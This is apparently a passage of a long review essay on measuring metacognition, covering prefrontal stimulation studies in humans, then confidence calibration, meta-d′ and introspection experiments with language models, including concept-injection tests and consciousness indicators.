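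None of these experiments could settle the question alone. The critics estimated from simulations that the original experiment had about a 31% chance of detecting a real effect. After exclusions, the first replication had a 41% chance and the second 31%. If the effect is real, both replications would miss it about 41% of the time (0.59 × 0.69). If there is no effect, both would find nothing about 90% of the time, assuming the usual 5% false positive rate. The two negative results are therefore only about twice as likely if there is no effect as if there is one.

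By the same calculation, the original positive result favours a real effect by about 6 to 1 (31% against 5%), which would outweigh the two failures. So the disagreement is largely about whether the 2010 result counts as evidence, given that 13 of its 20 participants had at least one block with extreme rates. Even if it does, 6 to 1 is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

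### Later evidence on the prefrontal cortex

Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, used the original task and its visibility ratings, and positioned the coil using brain scans. Prefrontal stimulation did not impair metacognition among the 21 people they analysed, with a Bayes factor of about 8 in favour of no effect. But it lowered metacognitive efficiency in a second task with illusory shapes, in which people see edges that are not drawn.

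This positive result is weak. The Bayes factor was only about 2 after an outlier was removed, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be due to chance. The prefrontal stimulation was also only about half as intense as the stimulation of the other sites, which weakens the negative result.

*Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* (Lapate, Samaha and colleagues, 2020) provides the best support for the original finding. This study also used brain scans to guide the coil. Participants saw faces for about 17 milliseconds, judged whether they were upright or upside down, and rated how clearly they had seen them on a four-point scale. At the contrast closest to each person's threshold, prefrontal stimulation in 28 people lowered AUROC2 (p = 0.027) and meta-d′ (p = 0.046) but did not significantly change d′.

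However, meta-d′ − d′, which corrects for performance, did not fall significantly at that contrast (p = 0.094). Across all six contrasts, the effect of stimulation on this difference depended significantly on contrast (p = 0.005), with impairment only at intermediate levels. Stimulation had no significant effect when the same people judged whether faces were happy or fearful.

Lapate and colleagues found that stimulation raised visibility ratings on errors, whereas Rounis and colleagues had reported in 2010 that it lowered ratings on correct answers. Either change lowers meta-d′, but they suggest different changes in experience, if they reflect experience at all.

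Other studies have found that stimulation improves metacognition. Rahnev and colleagues (2016) found an improvement after applying theta-burst stimulation to either the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or a site nearer the front. Lapate and colleagues point out that the dorsolateral site was farther forward than theirs or the one used in 2010. In *Continuous Theta Burst Stimulation to the left anterior medial prefrontal cortex*, Hobot, Skóra and colleagues (2023) also found higher metacognitive efficiency, along with lower awareness ratings on errors.

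Perhaps these areas normally add something irrelevant to people's ratings, so suppressing them improves metacognition. But if either better or worse metacognition can count as evidence of a role for the prefrontal cortex, the prediction is much easier to satisfy. A proper test has to specify the site and the direction of the effect in advance.

The timing of prefrontal stimulation may also matter. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* describes an experiment in which two monkeys wagered time on their perceptual decisions. Stimulating part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during the decision lowered metacognitive efficiency in both animals, but stimulating it during the wager did not.

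Some brain stimulation changes only how confident people are. *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* (Mattes and Soutschek, 2025) found that a weak electric current over the upper middle part of the prefrontal cortex lowered confidence without affecting accuracy. *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, a study with 88 participants, found that parietal theta-burst stimulation reduced the influence of expectations on confidence but did not change meta-d′.

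Evidence from brain damage does not depend on whether magnetic stimulation was strong enough. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, found that patients with damage near the front of the prefrontal cortex had poor metacognition about perception but normal metacognition about memory. Such damage is a large and lasting disruption, but the study had only seven of these patients, and their damage was farther forward than the area Rounis and colleagues targeted.

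There is reasonably good evidence that the prefrontal cortex plays some role in metacognition, but the specific 2010 finding remains doubtful. In *Neural correlates of metacognition*, Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2024) concluded from 25 stimulation studies that people's judgments of their own memory and perception depend on the front and sides of the prefrontal cortex, but also on areas farther back.

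### Whether confidence expresses awareness

Even a clear effect on meta-d′ would bear on consciousness only if confidence ratings express subjects' awareness of their own perception. They may not, because the ideal observer in the signal detection model rates confidence from the evidence alone, without representing its own mental states.

In 2012, Fleming and colleagues likewise argued that people can base confidence on first-order evidence, meaning information about the stimulus itself. They also argued that when brain damage impairs confidence judgments but not task performance, the two must depend on partly separate processes. But higher-order theories require a representation of the perception as a mental state, which a separate process for confidence need not include.

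People's ratings of confidence and visibility can also differ. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2016), in *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, asked 20 people to judge whether faint stripes were horizontal or vertical. After each trial, participants rated how clearly they had seen the stripes and how confident they were in their answer. At the highest contrast, average confidence was 92% of the scale and average visibility was 73%. Confidence predicted accuracy better than visibility did. When participants answered incorrectly, however, their visibility ratings rose with the contrast of the stripes, while their confidence ratings did not.

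The same trials, with the same d′, therefore give two values of metacognitive sensitivity, depending on whether people rate visibility or confidence. Confidence ratings better separate right answers from wrong ones, but if visibility ratings are closer to visual experience, confidence is the poorer guide to what people saw. This also complicates comparing the 2010 experiment, which used visibility ratings, with the replication by Bor and colleagues, which used confidence ratings.

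Rausch and Zehetleitner argue that higher-order theory can accommodate the difference between visibility and confidence ratings. For example, people might represent both that they are seeing stripes and that they probably know the answer, and base each rating on a different representation. In that case, the experiment needs to measure the representation of seeing, but meta-d′ calculated from confidence may measure the representation of knowing instead.

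More extreme cases include some blindsight patients, who report feeling that something happened without seeing it and are fairly confident in their guesses. Rausch and Zehetleitner also describe an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex, delivered about a tenth of a second after a stimulus, stopped healthy people from seeing it. Their confidence still strongly tracked their accuracy. *Working Memory and Consciousness* cites work by Charles and colleagues in which people detected their own errors above chance even when stimuli were subliminal. It concludes that metacognitive judgments can't be used to assess perceptual consciousness.

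Metacognition can depend on planned movements. *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* reports that when the premotor cortex, which helps prepare actions, was stimulated, the M-ratio was lower if the stimulation was incongruent with the person's response than if it was congruent. Information about one's own actions thus appears to contribute to confidence, so a fall in meta-d′ at constant d′ need not mean that anything looked different.

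### Blind insight

In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) reported the reverse of blindsight, in people who answered at chance but were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The researchers analysed data from 450 people who had memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules and rated their confidence.

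Some people score low through bad luck and would do better on other trials, so Scott and colleagues selected people whose d′ was zero or below on the first 75% of trials and analysed only the last 25%. On those final trials, the 33 people selected had an average d′ of −0.06 but an average meta-d′ of 1.10, significantly above zero. They were right less often than chance when they said they were guessing, and about as often as chance when they had some confidence.

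An ordinary signal detection observer with a d′ of zero can't be more confident when correct than when wrong. Scott and colleagues suggest that people who showed this pattern may have unconsciously detected some of their errors after answering and lowered their confidence. The pattern supports the idea of a process separate from the first-order decision, but such a process could detect errors without making any perception conscious.

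The finding is also tentative. The test had only 60 or 64 strings, so each person completed 15 or 16 trials in the final quarter, far fewer than the 100 that Rahnev recommends for the M-ratio. The meta-d′ of 1.10 had a standard error of 0.43. Other measures, including a 9-point difference in accuracy between confident answers and guesses, agreed in direction but came from the same trials.

### The critics and the replies

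In *Deflating inflation*, Abid (2019) argues that we can't infer how things look to someone from how confident they are. A person with their eyes shut may be certain about what is in front of them without seeing it. A student persuaded by Descartes that the senses may always deceive us may lose confidence in every perceptual judgment, but their vision stays the same. Abid accepts that people who defend this inference may dismiss these cases as extreme, but argues that they need an independent reason to link confidence with visual experience. Without one, they assume the theory that the data are supposed to support.

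Abid makes the same complaint about blindsight. Ko and Lau chose to explain "patterns of behavior that presumably reflect the disturbed nature of conscious awareness" because experience is hard to define precisely. Abid objects that whether the behavior reflects disturbed awareness is the point in dispute.

In correspondence with Abid, which Abid reports, Lau replied that perception itself involves decisions, so the processes behind detection and confidence may count as part of perception. Abid answers that this either just broadens the definition of "perception" or needs further evidence.

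Lau's later theory offers a better reply. Closer To Truth's *Lau’s Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* explains that, on this theory, a perception is conscious when a higher-order representation marks it as a reliable reflection of the world right now. The student's philosophical doubts could then lower their confidence without changing this marking, and the person with closed eyes has no perception to mark. But this reply makes confidence ratings less useful as a test, because if deliberate doubt can change ratings without changing the higher-order representation, stimulation might too.

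### What a positive or null result would mean

A reliable fall in meta-d′ at constant d′ would count against a simple first-order theory, on which awareness is just the strength of the sensory signal, because that signal also determines d′. It would not count against a theory on which experience occurs in the sensory cortex and confidence is a later judgment about it. It also would not favour higher-order theory over global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. As Hobot and colleagues note, both theories give the prefrontal cortex a critical role in visual awareness.

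A null result would also be hard to interpret. It would challenge the combined claim that awareness requires higher-order representation, that ratings express this representation, and that the representation depends on the stimulated area. A higher-order theorist could give up only the last of these claims. Bor and colleagues also suggested that safe levels of stimulation may be too weak to affect metacognition.

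But they saw their null results as consistent with experiments that remove the need to report. When each eye sees a different image, perception switches between the two. Frässle and colleagues tracked these switches from involuntary eye movements instead of asking participants to report them, and found much less prefrontal activity. Much of the activity in earlier studies may have come from reporting the switches. The same concern applies to meta-d′, which researchers can calculate only from reports.

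A more informative experiment would collect visibility and confidence ratings on the same trials, as Rausch and Zehetleitner did, before and after prefrontal stimulation. If confidence became less accurate but visibility ratings followed stimulus contrast as before, stimulation would probably have affected people's judgments of their answers rather than what they saw. If visibility ratings also stopped following contrast while d′ stayed the same, the case for a change in awareness would be much stronger, though a first-order theorist could still say that only the reports had changed.

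## Confidence and introspection in language models

Language models can supply the data for meta-d′ as easily as people can. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each sentence went into a new conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the sentiment task and 10,000 of each of the others.

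| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
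| Deleted word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Deleted word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio was reliably below 1. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, M-ratio hardly changed from task to task, while AUROC2 rose and fell with d′. The rank correlation between AUROC2 and d′ was 0.9 across the nine combinations of model and task. AUROC2 and M-ratio can rank models differently. DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 to 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 to 0.77).

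The models' use of the confidence scale probably contributed to this reversal, along with task performance. Outside the sentiment task, they used only part of the scale, and Mistral essentially used two of the five levels. Using few levels lowers AUROC2 because many correct answers and errors receive the same confidence rating. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d′ of 1.77 on the speech-or-writing task, an unbiased criterion and a fine-grained scale would have an AUROC2 of about 0.77, well above the 0.67 observed.

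Capable models also make few errors, which is a practical problem for the method. With a d′ above 3, only about one answer in twenty is wrong, so even 20,000 trials give little more than 1,000 errors. Tasks therefore have to get harder as models improve.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether models adjust their answers to risk. When the prompt described one of the two answers as risky, the models usually gave it less often. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's criterion was −1.43 when one answer was risky and 0.77 when the other was. This adjustment is useful, but it is a change in response bias, which an observer can make without monitoring itself.

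### The effect of the confidence scale

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that a model's confidence ratings depend heavily on the scale used. They gave six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three most common made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

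A scale from 0 to 20 gave the highest M-ratio for all six models and for a seventh, smaller one. The gain over a 0 to 100 scale ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B. Scales that started at 60 gave much lower M-ratios, with GPT-5.2's falling from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of ratings were clearly outside the permitted range.

The preference for round numbers is well supported, but the effect on metacognition is less certain. Dai and Wang rescale every rating to run from 0 to 1, count those above a cutoff such as 0.9 as high confidence, and define meta-d′ as the z-score of the hit rate minus that of the false alarm rate. That is the formula for type 2 d′, so the score depends on where the cutoff falls. If a model answers "95" whatever the scale, its rating becomes 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 100, which is above a cutoff of 0.9, but 0.875 on a scale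 of 60 to 100, which is below it. The score could then change even though the model gave identical ratings.

They calculate d′ by comparing confidence with correctness, because a mathematics problem has no S1 and S2 for the model to choose between. Their M-ratios are therefore not comparable with those from two-choice tasks, and may not measure efficiency at all.

### Open-ended questions

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ran into this problem and changed the method in response. Four models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 224,000 trials. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and two versions of Llama 3 8B.

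Cacioli measured a model's confidence in an answer by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, rather than by asking the model for a rating. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a language model produces text, and the model assigns a probability to each. This measure avoids the clustering of ratings on round numbers, but it also reflects how predictable the wording is, and some companies do not release token probabilities for their models. A model's stated confidence could also differ from its token probabilities and give a different M-ratio.

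The first version of the paper used the M-ratio. An open-ended question has no pair of stimuli and no two-way decision, so the analysis has to treat correctness as the stimulus and the level of confidence as the response. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness. If the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions of equal width, the ratio is 1 however far apart the distributions are, so a model whose confidence barely separates correct from incorrect answers gets the same score as one whose confidence separates them well.

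Real distributions differ in width, which moves the M-ratio away from 1. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with an index of this difference in width, so their ranking almost entirely reflected the shapes of the distributions rather than metacognition.

The second version replaced the M-ratio with normalised meta-I, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. Mistral had the lowest accuracy and the highest meta-I, Gemma had the reverse, and the rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I was −1.00.

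This pattern came largely from a marking error. An automated scorer compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and it often marked a right answer wrong when it appeared inside a longer sentence. A check against 1,200 human judgments showed that the scorer had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After correction, Mistral's accuracy on the main set of questions rose from 43% to 56%, and its normalised meta-I fell from 0.33 to 0.21, which moved it from first to third. The rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on that set and was zero on the other. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or below arises by chance one time in six.

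The corrected scorer still rejects some right answers, which made up 18% of a sample of its rejections. Some results were more robust. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Normalised meta-I also predicted how much a model would gain from withholding its less confident answers. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the untuned Llama model, but only from 63% to 80% for Gemma. However, the simpler AUROC2 ranked the models identically, so normalised meta-I added little here.

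Servajean and Servajean say that researchers can apply meta-d′ to open-ended questions after relabelling answers as "correct" or "incorrect", but that this may violate the model's assumptions, and some researchers avoid it. Cacioli's objection seems more serious, because more data or a better fit cannot help if both halves of the M-ratio measure the same thing. Researchers who want an M-ratio for factual knowledge can instead ask two-choice questions, such as whether a statement is true.

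Newer models have since replaced most of those in these experiments, so the results are more useful for showing how the measures behave than for ranking current models.

### Confidence without introspection

Even a sound M-ratio does not show that a model introspects. Any reader can see that the film review "not the disaster I expected" is hard to classify as positive or negative. A model could get a high M-ratio by giving low confidence to sentences like this, using first-order evidence alone, without any access to its own states. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that their models genuinely monitor themselves.

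In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, so that its report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. The report must also come from a second-order representation, meaning a representation of another of the model's states. Privileged access is not enough because everything a model does uses its internal states, including tasks that no one calls introspection, such as classifying a review as positive.

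They first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who recorded a Llama model's activations, the numbers the network computes, as it read descriptions of right and wrong actions. The researchers turned these activations into labels and showed the model some labelled sentences. The model could then predict the labels of new sentences, apparently by reading its own activations.

But the labels were closely related to what the sentences meant, so the model could have learned to sort sentences by meaning instead. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the unprocessed input words matched or outperformed the model. The classifier result is the stronger evidence, because arbitrary labels may be harder to learn from a few examples.

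Other experiments control for the input better. According to Singh and colleagues, the most carefully controlled positive result comes from Plunkett and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products for 100 imaginary people, using random weights for features such as size or price. The training data never stated the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Untrained models could not guess the weights.

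This is good evidence of self-knowledge that goes beyond the prompt. But it may not be monitoring. Training could have stored a fact such as "I care a lot about size", which the model later retrieves like any other fact.

### Injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested introspection by changing a model's internal state directly. Lindsey found a pattern for the word "dust" by recording a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

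A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and identified the concept correctly, because a model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting the injected concept, "ocean", but still mentioned it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

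This is a type 1 task in which the stimulus is the model's own state. If we count zero false alarms as half of one, a common correction, a hit rate of 20% gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of about 1.7, which is a strong bias towards answering "no". This bias may partly explain the low hit rate. Consistent with this, some model versions trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. Measuring meta-d′ would also require the model to rate its confidence in each report.

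Lindsey suggests that the model may detect anomalies, meaning activations that are unusual for the context. Singh and colleagues tested this idea by adding trials in which they did not alter the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. They used openly available models because they could not alter the activations of the Claude models.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern but also frequently reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Neither reliably told the two manipulations apart when given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. Llama tended to answer "injection", and Qwen "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result and failed the three-way test.

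These results undermine the claim that the models recognize injections as injections. They are weaker evidence against introspection in general, because a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal state, and a model could detect that change correctly but be wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that passing their test would not prove second-order representation. In a separate experiment by Lindsey, Claude models could often name a concept injected over a sentence and still copy out the sentence, so they did not simply confuse the concept with the text.

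Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, responded with a test in which the text never changes. They showed a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none".

| Model | Correct position when injected | Correct "none" when not |
|---|---|---|
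| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. For each model, the researchers selected the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy on other concepts is probably lower. Accuracy also depended on the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

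Zou and colleagues then traced the reports to attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. Changing the output of a few dozen "gate" heads altered whether the model reported a position at all. One or two "router" heads influenced which position it reported. When the researchers redirected the router heads to another word, that word's position became the model's most common answer.

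The text was identical on every trial, so the input could not have revealed the position, and the test therefore meets the condition of privileged access. Whether it shows introspection depends on the definition. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspection if the change causes the report internally and the report is more than a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues would ask whether any part of the network represents the change as a change in the model's own processing. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large. Such a rule would have privileged access and could be accurate, but few people would call this introspection.

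### Metacognitive monitoring as an indicator of consciousness

According to higher-order theories, the difference between detecting a state and representing it matters for consciousness. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues used scientific theories of consciousness to list indicators of consciousness in AI. One of them, HOT-3, is based on higher-order theories and requires an agent that forms beliefs, acts on them, and is strongly disposed to update them in response to metacognitive monitoring. An M-ratio cannot establish that a system meets this requirement, because it does not show whether monitoring changes any beliefs.

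Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for HOT-3 in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They gave the models questions with misleading claims, such as that the capital of France is New York. As a model reasoned, they measured how often they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from its activations, and treated these frequencies as the strengths of two competing beliefs. When they strengthened the belief that the model had not acted on, its final answer shifted in the expected direction in 67% to 85% of cases.

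To test monitoring, the researchers showed the models 30 questions labelled by whether a belief had been weak, medium or strong, then asked them to label new questions. The models were right on 42% to 54% of factual questions, compared with 33% for guessing. On questions about ambiguous pronouns, Gemma scored 39% to 43% and Llama scored barely above chance. When the researchers injected the false answer into Gemma's activations on factual questions, Gemma predicted that this belief was strong 47% of the time, up from 17%.

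Singh and colleagues found that a classifier given only two names from a factual question's prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", could predict the labels about as well as the models, or better. They suggest that the labels partly reflect how common the names are. If so, an injection that changes how a model processes a name could change its prediction without any monitoring. The result shows that the models could have predicted the labels without privileged access, but not that they used the same shortcut, because the classifier learned from many more examples than they did.

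The experiment also tested only whether models can report the strength of their beliefs. HOT-3 requires them to use such monitoring to revise their beliefs, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave open whether or how models do this. They call their evidence of monitoring preliminary and say that meeting the indicator would not prove consciousness. Lindsey also advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from the injection results.

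How much any indicator should count depends on one's theory of consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a model that combines confidence in different theories with evidence about a system. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.
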